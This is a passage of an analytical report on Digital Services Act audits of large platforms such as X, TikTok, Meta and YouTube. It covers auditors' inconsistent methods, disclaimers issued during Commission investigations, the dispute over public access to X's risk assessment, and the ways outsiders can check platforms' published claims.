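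These are specific failures in documents the companies had already published, so the audits did more than confirm that paperwork existed. But Zornetta also found that few auditors systematically compared the companies' reports with the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, where platforms must submit a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. A comparison could reveal that a platform had reported different numbers of removals to the public and the Commission. An auditor who only traces the published number back to the platform's internal records could miss this.

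Annabell, in *DSA Audits*, looked at a single duty across eight social media platforms. Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial, which influencers need to do when a company pays them to promote something. All eight platforms passed, four of them with comments, but the auditors had done very different amounts of work:

- All eight audits included questions to management or the staff responsible for controls, and this was the only procedure they had in common.
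- On the seven platforms with a disclosure tool, the auditors opened it to check that users could reach it. X had no such tool and relied on hashtags such as #ad.
- In five audits, the auditor inspected the tool's code.
- In two, the auditor checked whether the label had been translated into EU languages.
- Only Deloitte's report on LinkedIn gave a sample size, and the sample was one video.

Reports by the same firm also differed. EY audited five of the eight platforms and described its work in varying detail. Its report on Pinterest did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest promotes to influencers. A reader can't tell whether EY overlooked the label or considered it outside the duty.

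A positive conclusion can also weaken an auditor's recommendation. FTI advised X to add a label for commercial posts, but X declined, partly because FTI had already found it compliant.

Earlier research by Annabell and colleagues had found the disclosure tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube hard to find or see. The auditors were not necessarily wrong to pass them, because Article 26(2) does not define how visible or accessible a tool must be. But none of the auditors proposed a threshold. Without one, a platform could be judged compliant whether its labels are prominent or noticed by few users.

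Solarova and colleagues examined fewer reports in more depth. They compared how auditors checked three sets of rules about algorithms in four reports from 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The rules cover advertising to minors, advertising based on sensitive personal data, and users' control over recommendations. Two researchers read each report in full, and the team then recorded the methods, evidence, stated limitations and conclusion for each platform and rule.

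The rule on minors bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but published neither an accuracy figure nor a description of the test. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted a definition of reasonable certainty based on the age a user had stated. Meta showed no advertisements to users who said they were minors, so it passed. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would not have counted as a minor under this definition.

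KPMG was more open about what it didn't know when it audited users' control over recommendations on TikTok. It could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems to determine whether users' choices had worked properly throughout the audited period. EY passed YouTube's controls based on its before-and-after comparison. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit limitations reach negative conclusions, while poorly supported claims receive positive ones.

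The evidence for this pattern is thin, though if it held it would be a serious flaw, since it would reward auditors for looking less closely. The contrast depends on one TikTok audit by one firm, and one of the results that Solarova and colleagues cite is a disclaimer caused by a Commission investigation. The individual examples are more persuasive. Regardless of the TikTok results, the definition of "reasonable certainty" in the Meta audits is a weak test of whether children see targeted advertising.

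All three studies relied on the public versions of the reports. These let researchers compare the auditors' criteria, described procedures and conclusions, and spot contradictions with a platform's published policies, but they can't show whether an auditor carried out a procedure, or did it well. EY, for example, may have measured YouTube's accuracy and left the figure out of the public report. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say they couldn't see the confidential annexes with the technical details. The studies are therefore good evidence that the published reasons are inconsistent and often incomplete, but weaker evidence about the quality of the underlying work.

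### The 2026 round so far

The 2026 round is unfinished, and no count comparable to KPMG's is available for it yet. The clearest new result Scott and Jahangir report is FTI Consulting's second negative finding on Pornhub's protection of minors. Pornhub had not changed its position on age verification in the full audit cycle since the first finding.

The two pornography sites got opposite results in 2025. Pornhub's auditor found it non-compliant on protecting minors, while Stripchat's gave it a positive conclusion on everything. Stripchat may have protected children better, or its auditor may have used an easier standard. The results alone don't show which, because each auditor had to work largely from the company's own benchmarks at the time.

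In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which now serve as a common benchmark for this duty. Under them, asking users to declare their own age is not enough, and high-risk content requires age verification. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection processes with the guidelines. Meta, for example, describes them as "fully integrated" into its approach. The guidelines are not binding, so a company can still argue for a different solution. But an auditor can ask why it departed from a published standard, which is a stronger position than judging a benchmark the company wrote for itself.

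The scope of the audits has also grown. Companies that signed the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which contains 44 commitments and 128 measures, face their first audits under it. New rules on giving researchers access to data took effect on 29 October 2025. In the previous round, auditors had marked much of the duty to provide this access as not applicable for about half the services. These additions could change the share of positive conclusions even if every company behaved as it did in 2025. Anyone comparing the rounds will need to separate the obligations audited in both years from those audited for the first time in 2026.

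## What happens when evidence is missing or a regulator is already investigating?

Auditors issue a disclaimer of opinion when they reach no conclusion on an obligation. This can happen because the company did not hand over a document, because nobody kept the records, or because the auditor had access but decided to wait for the Commission. KPMG's (2025) benchmark of the first round lists the disclaimer as a result alongside "positive with comments" and "negative", but readers need to know the reason for a disclaimer before inferring anything about the company.

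### The company does not produce the document

The clearest example comes from X's first audit, which FTI Consulting carried out for the year to 23 August 2024 and reported in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). Article 34(2) of the Act requires a company to consider how five parts of its service affect its systemic risks, including its "data related practices", such as what it collects about users and how it uses that information. X told FTI that it had assessed these practices separately from the main risk assessment. FTI wrote of the separate assessment that it "has not seen this document".

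FTI also asked several times for the documents behind the risk assessment, which Article 34(3) requires companies to keep for at least three years. X didn't supply them, so FTI couldn't tell whether X had kept them or had ever created them, and it gave no conclusion on that duty. But the summary at the front of the report states that X "does not preserve the documents", which would be a breach. The evidence doesn't support that claim, because X may have kept the documents without sharing them.

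FTI also could not interview some of the specialists it needed to ask about safeguards, and part of the written evidence was redacted. In some areas it collected less evidence because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged. Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice from lawyers, may be a good reason to withhold a document, but commercial sensitivity is a weaker one because the DSA binds auditors to confidentiality and lets the company cut trade secrets from the public version of the report.

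A missing file makes a breach more likely, but an auditor cannot treat it as proof. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 20 of 100 companies have breached a duty. Ten of those 20 fail to produce the relevant file, and so do 8 of the 80 compliant companies, because they are disorganised. Of the 18 companies with no file, 10 are in breach, so a missing file raises the probability of a breach from 20 to about 56 per cent. That probability gives a regulator good reason to demand the file, but it is far below the high confidence that a negative conclusion requires.

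The auditor can be much surer that the company failed to cooperate, which is itself a breach. Yet FTI's list of audited obligations omits Article 37, which includes the duty to give auditors access, so FTI gave no verdict on X's failure to answer its requests. BDO, X's next auditor, did include Article 37.

### Nobody can reconstruct the record

A company may cooperate fully and still have no evidence to give because nobody recorded it at the time. For example, when KPMG checked users' control over TikTok's recommendations, it lacked evidence about past changes to the system.

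Testing the live app can't fill this kind of gap. If an auditor tries a control in July and it works, engineers may still have broken it in February and repaired it in March. Even with one test every 30 days, a failure lasting nine days has a 70 per cent chance of falling entirely between two tests.

To reconstruct the whole period, the auditor would need a dated log of every change, archived versions of the system, or saved results from automatic daily tests. The DSA's three-year retention rule covers the documents behind a risk assessment, but there is no equivalent rule for every version of a recommender system. An auditor who reports the gap tells the company what to start recording, but this helps only later audits because it can't recover the missing evidence.

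TikTok was not alone in this. When auditors examined the duties on recommender systems in 2025, KPMG found no service whose internal controls were mature enough for the auditor to rely on them alone. Auditors had to examine the systems' actual results as well, or instead.

The online fashion retailer Zalando is a less clear case. In KPMG's benchmark for 2025, Zalando, Facebook and Instagram had the largest shares of obligations left without a conclusion, at between 17 and 20 per cent each. For Facebook and Instagram, the main reason was Commission investigations, but Zalando's auditor, Deloitte, cited insufficient evidence. Zalando often had controls in place, but they were never strong enough to support an opinion. KPMG doesn't explain whether the missing records never existed or whether Zalando lost or withheld them. Zalando's algorithms are presumably simpler than TikTok's, so complexity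 is unlikely to be the only cause of such gaps.

Sometimes evidence is missing because the event that would have produced it never happened. BDO's 2025 audit of X lists 14 obligations that no event had triggered during the period, such as the duty to act in a crisis declared by the Commission. For these, BDO checked only how X had designed its processes. A year earlier, FTI had rated X "positive" on crisis response, although no crisis had occurred, and on giving data to approved researchers, although no request had arrived. In these cases, "positive" means only that the company seemed ready to do what the law requires, which is a weaker claim than saying it had done so.

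### The auditor waits for the Commission

In the first round, auditors reached no conclusion on the risk assessment and mitigation duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, all of which the Commission was investigating. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook. These covered risk assessment and mitigation, but also areas including reports of illegal content, users' complaints, deceptive design and the protection of minors. KPMG gave no conclusion on six provisions for TikTok.

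As far as the reports show, these companies hid nothing from their auditors. EY wrote that Facebook's owner "did not impose any limitations on our procedures" and had cooperated fully with requests related to the investigation. EY's difficulty was that the Commission might have "potentially significant contrary evidence" that EY had not seen.

The practice follows a position paper from the European Contact Group, an association of audit firms that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. According to Albert, the paper advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating.

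BDO spells out the reasoning in the second audit report that X published:

1. The Commission has opened proceedings, which indicates that X's measures may not comply.
2. BDO has not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons, or of the criteria behind them.
3. Without it, BDO cannot identify all the risks to X's compliance or design adequate tests.
4. BDO therefore lacks the evidence for a conclusion, because of circumstances outside X's control.

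BDO applied this to ten provisions, including the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Because of these gaps, it gave X a "negative" overall opinion even though none of its conclusions was negative, which was contrary to the Commission's rule. It stated that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Someone who read only the overall opinion would think BDO had found a breach.

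The argument about evidence has some merit, because the Commission can question companies under threat of fines and receives complaints and research that an auditor may never see. An auditor who knows that the Commission has possible counter-evidence has reason to be careful about certifying compliance.

But this argument would rule out a positive conclusion on any duty, because an auditor can never be sure that nobody else has contrary evidence. The European Commission asks for "sufficient evidence", not certainty. An open investigation makes unseen evidence more likely, so the auditor should do more work before reaching a positive conclusion, but one may still be possible.

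Auditors could also obtain some of what the Commission has. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations by early 2026. An auditor with a right to all relevant data can ask to read the companies' answers. Once the Commission issues preliminary findings, the company can also inspect the investigation file. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* notes this in the cases of Meta and TikTok. Confidentiality terms might limit what the company could pass on, but the auditor would at least know the Commission's reasons.

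The possibility of unseen evidence is also, at most, a reason to withhold a "positive" conclusion. Evidence of a breach that the auditor has not seen could not overturn a negative one. If a risk assessment lacks an analysis that the law requires, more evidence against the company won't supply it. The Commission might conceivably have evidence in the company's favour, but the company has every reason to show that evidence to its auditor itself.

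Albert suspects another motive. An auditor that passes a company could face professional or legal challenge if the Commission later finds a breach. This is his inference, since the stated justification concerns evidence. BDO's report disclaims responsibility to anyone other than X "to the fullest extent permitted by law", but auditors in many fields use such wording, so it is weak evidence of why BDO withheld these particular conclusions.

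### Is the practice lawful?

Holznagel argues that Article 37 has no provision that explicitly allows auditors to skip obligations under investigation. He considers three defences they might raise and rejects each:

- **Sensitive information.** The DSA lets a company remove confidential passages from the published report. That is no reason to leave the audit undone, and the auditors did not claim that it was.
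- **Lack of cooperation.** An auditor might have a case for stopping if the company withheld evidence because of the investigation. EY reported the opposite.
- **Self-incrimination.** A company might object that the audit forces it to produce evidence against itself. Holznagel answers that the principle should protect only against punishment, such as fines, and not against measures to prevent future harm. Companies also have much weaker rights here than individuals, and the auditors had not raised the point.

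The auditors' best reply is that the DSA must allow for some gaps, because it requires them to explain why they could not audit an element or reach a conclusion. BDO cites the corresponding rule in the Commission's audit regulation. But this requirement does not give auditors general permission to leave gaps, and they still have to show that the missing evidence made a conclusion impossible.

Holznagel has a stronger point about testing. He argues that the opening of an investigation should be one of the things that give an auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make direct tests compulsory. An investigation would then oblige the auditor to test more, whereas the European Contact Group treats it as grounds for not reaching a conclusion. Holznagel's reading isn't certain, because the regulation doesn't include investigations in its list of sources. But BDO itself wrote that the proceedings indicate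 possible non-compliance, and it is hard to see how that would not raise a reasonable doubt.

Albert also objects on practical grounds that auditors who wait until the courts have settled every appeal could stay silent for years on the duties where outside scrutiny matters most. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and BDO was still declining to give a conclusion in August 2025. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice, which left auditors free to continue it.

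An auditor that issues a disclaimer can still include recommendations in its report. FTI reached "no conclusion" on X's supporting documents but recommended that the company index them and have them ready. According to Albert, KPMG also advised AliExpress on new features while issuing a disclaimer on the company's systemic risk duties. An auditor that feels unable to reach a conclusion could also publish the tests it ran and what it saw.

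### What FTI concluded about X

FTI is not a member of the group, according to Albert, and did not follow the group's advice. FTI began work on 17 March 2024, three months after the Commission opened its investigation of X's risk management, but still reached conclusions on the main duties. X was the only service in the first round to receive negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

| Duty | FTI's conclusion | Main reason |
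|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | Positive with comments | The approach was logical, but X finished late |
| Assess how the service's design and systems affect those risks, Article 34(2) | Negative | The assessment did not explicitly cover these systems for each risk |
| Keep supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | X did not supply them |
| Take effective measures against the risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | X could not show that its measures worked |

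FTI based its negative conclusion on Article 34(2) largely on X's own risk assessment. In the section on illegal products, for example, X listed five risks and five controls, but did not link any control to a particular risk or state what effect it expected the controls to have. X still rated the remaining risk at half the original level. FTI could see without any confidential files that the assessment gave no reason for the reduction.

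FTI also objected to how X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X presented the policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI said that leaving the posts up could also create a risk and that X should have assessed both effects. Most first-round auditors avoided criticizing a company's reasoning in this way.

The negative conclusion on mitigation has a weaker basis. X judged its controls by how much prohibited content users reported after its own systems had missed it, and FTI found no other measure of whether the controls worked. A low count could mean that there was little harmful content or that users weren't reporting it. FTI divided the duty into ten elements and found X fully compliant on two, partly compliant on four and non-compliant on two. It had too little evidence to judge the remaining two.

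Some of FTI's wording does not clearly separate missing evidence from evidence of a breach. FTI wrote that it could not reach reasonable assurance that X knew how effective its controls were, and "as such must find this obligation as negative". Strictly, a lack of assurance leads to a disclaimer. But FTI also had direct evidence that X relied on users to state their own age, which children can easily get around, and had no targeted measures to check it. That failure supports a negative conclusion even without the control tests that FTI could not complete.

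FTI was lenient elsewhere. It called X "non-compliant" for finishing its first risk assessment after the legal deadline, but still gave it a "positive with comments" verdict on Article 34(1), which means the company complied. It also described reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate for the likely benefits, which sounds less demanding than the Commission's "high" confidence. FTI followed standards from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, while BDO used the accountants' standard, ISAE 3000. This may have made it easier for FTI to reach a conclusion where an accounting firm would have given a disclaimer.

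FTI's audit is good evidence that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation, but it doesn't show that all of FTI's conclusions were right. FTI handled a possible clash with the Commission simply, by stating that its report was "without prejudice" to any proceedings and did not try to prejudge them. Such a statement might not protect an auditor from embarrassment or a lawsuit, but it makes clear that the Commission's decision is final.

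X refused FTI's recommendations on risk assessment and mitigation. Albert reports that X cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then changed auditors. The investigation also gave BDO a reason not to reach a conclusion.

### Auditors' conclusions beside the Commission's

If auditors' conclusions are reliable, they should usually agree with the Commission's findings on the same duty. The table compares the two for the main cases from 2024 to February 2026. It includes the October 2025 findings against Meta and the fine on X, although neither concerned risk assessment.

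| Service | What the Commission did | Auditor's conclusion on the same duties |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | August 2024: accepted binding commitments after raising concerns about risk assessment and mitigation | KPMG, 2024: none |
| AliExpress | June 2025: preliminary finding that it had failed to assess and mitigate the risks of illegal products | KPMG, 2024: none |
| Temu | July 2025: preliminary finding that it had not properly assessed the risks of illegal products | No audit report published by December 2025 |
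| Facebook and Instagram | October 2025: preliminary findings on reports of illegal content, appeals and researchers' access to data | EY, 2024: none on the main duties concerned for Facebook |
| TikTok | February 2026: preliminary finding that it had not adequately assessed or mitigated the risks of addictive design | KPMG, 2024: none |
| X | December 2025: €120 million fine over deceptive design, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data | FTI, 2024: negative on deceptive design, positive or positive with comments on the rest. BDO, 2025: none |

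The actions in the table differ in legal weight. A preliminary finding is the Commission's provisional view, which the company can contest before any final decision. Binding commitments can close a case without a finding that the company broke the law. Only the fine on X resulted from a final decision that the company had broken the law.

The TikTok Lite case shows how much a disclaimer can leave out. TikTok launched this version of its app in Spain and France in April 2024, with a programme that rewarded people for using it. The European Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and closed them 105 days later, after TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) reports that TikTok had not carried out a risk assessment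 before the launch.

KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's core assessment duty, even though the existence of an assessment is the easiest thing for an auditor to check. A separate, wider investigation of TikTok had been open since 19 February 2024, and according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, it also covered the app's design and its protection of minors. KPMG could have doubted TikTok's risk assessment as a whole and still reported whether this document existed.

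The Commission designated Temu in May 2024. In a preliminary finding, it criticised Temu's October 2024 risk assessment for relying on general information about the industry rather than details of Temu's own marketplace. An auditor could have spotted this by reading the assessment, but KPMG found no published audit report for Temu by December 2025, so outsiders could not check whether an auditor had.

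Only X's case allows a meaningful comparison between the auditor's findings and the Commission's. The Commission announced its preliminary view on the advertising archive in July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished its audit. FTI still found X compliant with all three paragraphs of Article 39, which covers the archive, with comments on two. The Commission later fined X, partly because the archive was missing data and was hard to access.

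FTI had encountered the access problem itself. The law requires the archive to be accessible through an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers' software request data automatically. When FTI tried X's API, it received an error message that its account had no access. It also found the instructions unclear, and wrote that it could not reach reasonable assurance on this element. It then declared X compliant with the obligation "overall", and wrote "Not Applicable" in the part of the report reserved for elements it could not audit.

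FTI and the Commission therefore seem to have disagreed about how serious the access problem was, rather than about facts that only the Commission knew. That weakens the European Contact Group's case, because FTI could have reached the Commission's conclusion from its own failed test. The missing data are harder to judge, because FTI wrote that it had checked each required item and found it present, and FTI and the Commission may have looked at different advertisements.

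The Commission and FTI both faulted X on deceptive design, but apparently for different reasons. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark because it suggested that X had verified who owned an account, when anyone could buy a checkmark. FTI instead criticised X in its summary for lacking an established process to find manipulative designs. Matching negative verdicts on an article in the table therefore don't prove that the auditor and the regulator found the same failure.

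When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not yet decided whether X had breached its risk assessment duties, so FTI's negative conclusions on those duties could not yet be compared with a Commission decision.

### Why the comparison gives no error rate

Counting the mismatches wouldn't give a reliable error rate for the auditors. There is only one usable case, and adding more cases chosen in the same way wouldn't solve the problem, because the Commission doesn't pick companies at random. KPMG found that its requests for information concentrated on systemic risk and that social media platforms received the most scrutiny. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* attributes the slow pace of enforcement partly to politics, including trade talks with the United States. So the cases that reach a decision may differ both from ordinary audits and from other serious suspicions.

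Suppose auditors reach 1,000 positive conclusions and 50 of them are wrong, a true error rate of 5 per cent. The Commission investigates the 20 that look most suspicious and finds a breach in 15. Counting only the investigated cases would give an error rate of 75 per cent. Now suppose the auditors withdraw their conclusions on those 20 as soon as the investigations open. The Commission's findings then contradict no conclusion still in force, so the apparent error rate falls to zero, although 35 of the other 980 conclusions are wrong.

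Dates can also make it hard to compare an audit with an investigation, as they do with BDO's audit and X's fine. An investigation can run for several years and cover conduct from outside the audited period, so the auditor and the Commission could both be right even if they disagree.

The table shows where auditors gave no answer. For the duties to assess and mitigate risk, it has no case where an auditor's conclusion can be compared with a Commission finding. To estimate how often auditors are wrong, the Commission would have to re-examine a random sample of the obligations they had passed, including many where nobody suspected a breach, covering the same period as the audit.

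## What can the public check when an assessment is withheld or redacted?

Journalists, researchers and users can compare a company's published documents with each other and with other data, and they can test the service itself. The Commission receives the full reports, but the published versions can come late and with passages blacked out.

### What companies must publish

Article 42 of the DSA covers the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report, the company's response to the audit, and any information about outside consultations. A company may publish its risk assessment before the three-month deadline, and the European Ombudsman noted in November 2025 that several had published theirs before their second audits were complete.

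Companies may cut passages on several grounds, but the European Commission's guidance on Article 42 makes confidentiality hard to claim, because the information must meet all three of these conditions:

- only a limited number of people know it
- disclosing it could seriously harm the company or someone else
- the interest at stake deserves protection, after weighing it against the public's interest in publication

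A company can't claim confidentiality for a whole report. It must justify each cut to the Commission and the national regulator, and show where each cut was made, for instance by blacking out the text.

If a company blacks out a table of error rates, readers know that the figures exist and that the Commission has them. If it calls a safeguard effective without giving figures or marking a redaction, the full version probably has no figures there either. But the company may have paraphrased confidential text that included them, which the guidance allows where absolutely necessary.

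Readers also have to check which year each document covers. Under the guidance, a company must publish its latest risk assessment even if no auditor has examined it yet, so the audit report published beside it may cover the previous year's assessment. For example, EY's first audit of YouTube examined the assessment that the Commission received in August 2023.

### The request for X's first assessment

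X published its first assessment 440 days after the Commission received it, on the last day of the three months allowed after the audit. In the first year, no audit was due until twelve months after the duties began. The wait should be shorter in later years if a company finishes its assessment at about the same time as its auditor finishes the audit, because it will then have roughly three months to publish both.

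A journalist tried to get X's assessment sooner, using the EU law that lets people request documents held by EU institutions. Under that law, the institution normally has to read each requested document and decide what it can release. The journalist asked for the assessment on 26 September 2023, 12 days after the Commission received it. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests, and the journalist asked it to reconsider the next day. It refused again on 20 June 2024, more than seven months later. By then it had opened its investigation of X, which it gave as a second reason.

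The Commission relied on a general presumption of non-disclosure instead of assessing the report passage by passage. For some kinds of file, such as those on mergers and state aid, EU courts allow an institution to presume that releasing any document in the file would do harm. The Commission argued that DSA investigations are similar, because it has comparable powers, collects sensitive business information and gives only the parties access to the file.

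The journalist complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024. In November the Ombudsman gave her preliminary view that the presumption was unreasonable. X published its redacted version 12 days later, but the journalist objected that X had removed key parts, so the case continued.

The European Commission refused the request in June 2024, while the audit was still under way. In March 2025 it added the argument that public reactions to an assessment "may cause interferences with the work of auditors" and could make it harder for companies to carry out the auditors' recommendations.

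In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration, meaning poor administration by an EU institution. She recommended that the European Commission assess the report individually, including the passages X had redacted, and release as much as possible. The Commission declined in February 2026, adding that it had not contested X's redactions. Her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May and upheld the finding, but she has no power to force the Commission to release anything.

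### Who had the better argument?

The Commission's best argument is that early release could discourage companies from including certain information in their reports. A company that expects to choose its own redactions may describe a weakness frankly to the regulator, but leave it out if a journalist might obtain the full text first. The Commission would also have to decide for itself which passages could help an attacker. The Ombudsman answered that the Commission could consult X before releasing anything, and that companies must cooperate with it or face fines. The concern still has some force, because the Commission can only fine a company for an omission it discovers.

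The Ombudsman's best argument is that the DSA requires companies to publish these assessments whether or not an investigation is open. No such duty applies to merger files. X could expect some passages to stay secret, but not the whole document. She also pointed out that companies assess similar risks every year and that investigations can be long, so the presumption could keep the Commission from examining one report after another.

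The Ombudsman was more persuasive because she asked the Commission to read the report and explain any refusal, which would still have let it protect sensitive passages. The Commission's guidance also weakens its case for waiting. According to the guidance, companies designated in April 2023 had no duty to publish their 2023 assessments, although the Commission encouraged them to. Yet in October 2024 the Commission had told the Ombudsman that X would have to publish its assessment by 27 November. If the guidance is right, the journalist might have waited for an assessment that X had no duty to publish.

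The argument that disclosure would interfere with the auditors' work was weaker. A reader who spots a missing risk gives the auditor a lead, and auditors already have to consider some outside evidence. The Commission gave no example of interference in its reply, and it announced preliminary findings against X in July 2024, while FTI was still working on the audit. The Ombudsman noted in her final decision that the Commission no longer relied on this argument.

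In 2026 the Commission argued that an individual's wish to scrutinise a platform is a private interest, and that its own supervision best protects the public interest. The Ombudsman disagreed, because such platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights.

The EU courts may still have to settle the wider question. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that the Commission wrote the presumption for DSA files into its own rules in December 2024 without citing any court ruling that supports it. Two challenges to those rules were pending when the Ombudsman made her recommendation. In February 2026 the EU's General Court (2026) dismissed a challenge to a similar refusal under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of large platforms, according to LexisNexis' *EU law weekly* (2026).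 That case concerned files on whether a company fell under the Act, so the ruling may not apply to a report that the law requires a company to publish.

### Comparing the published reports

Once a company publishes an assessment, anyone can confirm the first of the four claims, that the assessment exists. Readers can also compare it with the previous year's to look for gaps in the company's reasoning, which bear on whether its conclusions are sound.

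*Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) compared the 2025 reports of several large platforms with those from the year before. YouTube had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy, but Google's report did not mention the change. One would expect a company that loosens such a rule to consider whether the risk has grown. In its report, Meta discussed its looser rules on derogatory language and said it had assessed the risks beforehand. Readers can look for that earlier assessment because companies must also publish the assessments they make before launching features likely to affect their risks, though Meta could argue that a new policy is not a new feature.

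Bernard warns against inferring too much from an omission. The company may have wanted to shorten the report or draw less attention to the subject, or the text may no longer have applied.

Changes in wording can also mislead people who search the reports. Scott and Jahangir describe a public library of DSA reports that people can search with an AI assistant, but the search matches exact words. Bernard found that Google had replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" throughout the report. Someone who searched for the old terms might wrongly conclude that Google had dropped the subject.

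It is harder to compare companies with each other. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Google published no scale for severity, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. These are some of the 2024 ratings she reports:

| Service and risk | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, illegal content | Medium | Low |
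| Facebook, child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook, hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook, intellectual property infringement | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram, child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram, hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram, intellectual property infringement | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |

Pinterest's "low" and Facebook's "tier 2" are on different scales, so the table can't show which service is safer. Comparing Meta's two services makes more sense. According to Meta, its safeguards lower the risk of intellectual property infringement on Instagram but not on Facebook, and they lower the risk from child abuse material on Facebook by three tiers. Readers can't check those reductions from the ratings alone, but they can ask what evidence supports them.

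### What civil-society reviews found

Two reviews looked for that kind of evidence. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) examined three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It published its findings in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026); EDRi is a network of digital rights groups. ECNL considered only risks to fundamental rights. It saw some progress, but also five gaps:

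- Companies described risks in general terms.
- They paid less attention to fundamental rights than to other risks.
- They used irrelevant figures, or gave no evidence for their claims.
- They didn't show how consultations had influenced their decisions.
- They often overlooked differences between EU countries and languages.

The second review, *From First to Second Iteration* by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), covered risks to elections and public debate on seven services: Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. The two groups rated the companies on how they analysed their own design choices, how broadly they understood public debate, whether outsiders could assess their safeguards, and how open they were about staff and consultations. None of the 20 ratings was "strong"; 7 were "limited", 12 "weak" and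 1 "very weak".

All five companies scored "weak" or worse on whether outsiders could assess their safeguards. They listed many measures but gave no starting figures, measurable results or comparison with what would have happened without those measures. If a platform labels false claims about voting and the number of such claims falls by 20 per cent after an election, readers can't tell without a comparison whether the labels worked or people just stopped talking about voting.

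The ratings measure the quality of the written analysis, so a company can score well by writing a good report about a badly run service. If "very weak" counts as 1 point and "limited" as 3, X ties with Google and LinkedIn for the highest total, even though FTI had faulted X on both assessing and mitigating its risks.

Both groups also judged the reports against their own expectations. ECNL drew partly on recommendations it had helped write. The second review lists the questions behind its ratings but doesn't define the boundary between "weak" and "limited", so another reviewer might score the same report differently. Because both reviews relied on published reports, they can't show whether a company gave the missing evidence to its auditor or the Commission.

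Outsiders have few ways to check the second claim, which concerns whether staff followed a procedure. One small check is to ask outside organisations whether the company consulted them, which they can answer without seeing any internal files. Earlier work by the team behind the second review found that companies rarely held sustained consultations with groups working on elections, even when those groups had asked to take part.

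The regulators could tell the public more, because they have the full reports. The European Board for Digital Services and the Commission publish a yearly overview of systemic risks. Watolla found that the first overview listed safeguards without an assessment of whether they worked, and often didn't identify the sources of particular statements. A second overview appeared in July 2026, according to Civility Bureau's *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks* (2026).

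### Checking against other public data

Very large platforms must also publish transparency reports on their content moderation at least every six months, and the European Commission standardised the format from July 2025. Readers can compare figures from these reports and the public database of moderation decisions with a risk assessment to test the third claim, that the reported results are accurate.

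Bernard found that YouTube removed a quarter as many comments for hate speech in the first quarter of 2025 as in the second quarter of 2024, although it removed slightly more videos. Users may have posted fewer hateful comments, or YouTube may have enforced its rules less strictly. The figures don't show which, but readers can use them to ask Google why comment removals fell when video removals didn't.

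Readers can find some errors by comparing the figures a company publishes. If two figures for the same thing differ, at least one is wrong, but matching figures don't rule out an error, because both may come from the same faulty count. Auditors still find problems in the transparency reports themselves, which KPMG describes as "challenging" for platforms. X also blacks out many of its moderation figures, so readers have less to compare.

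Some figures are hard to interpret even if they are accurate. Scott and Jahangir report that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but they couldn't tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 76 per cent of such videos if there were 100 million of them, but less than 8 per cent if there were a billion.

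### Testing the service with simulated users

Researchers can also set up accounts, control what each one does and record what the service shows it. They don't need the company's assessment to do this.

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou studied the reasons TikTok gave users for recommending a video. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), they compared accounts that did nothing with accounts that liked, shared or followed. They found that TikTok told accounts that had never commented, "You commented on similar videos". They knew this was false because they controlled the accounts. The test checks the third claim, the accuracy of what a company reports, although here TikTok was reporting to its users. It doesn't show whether the videos were harmful.

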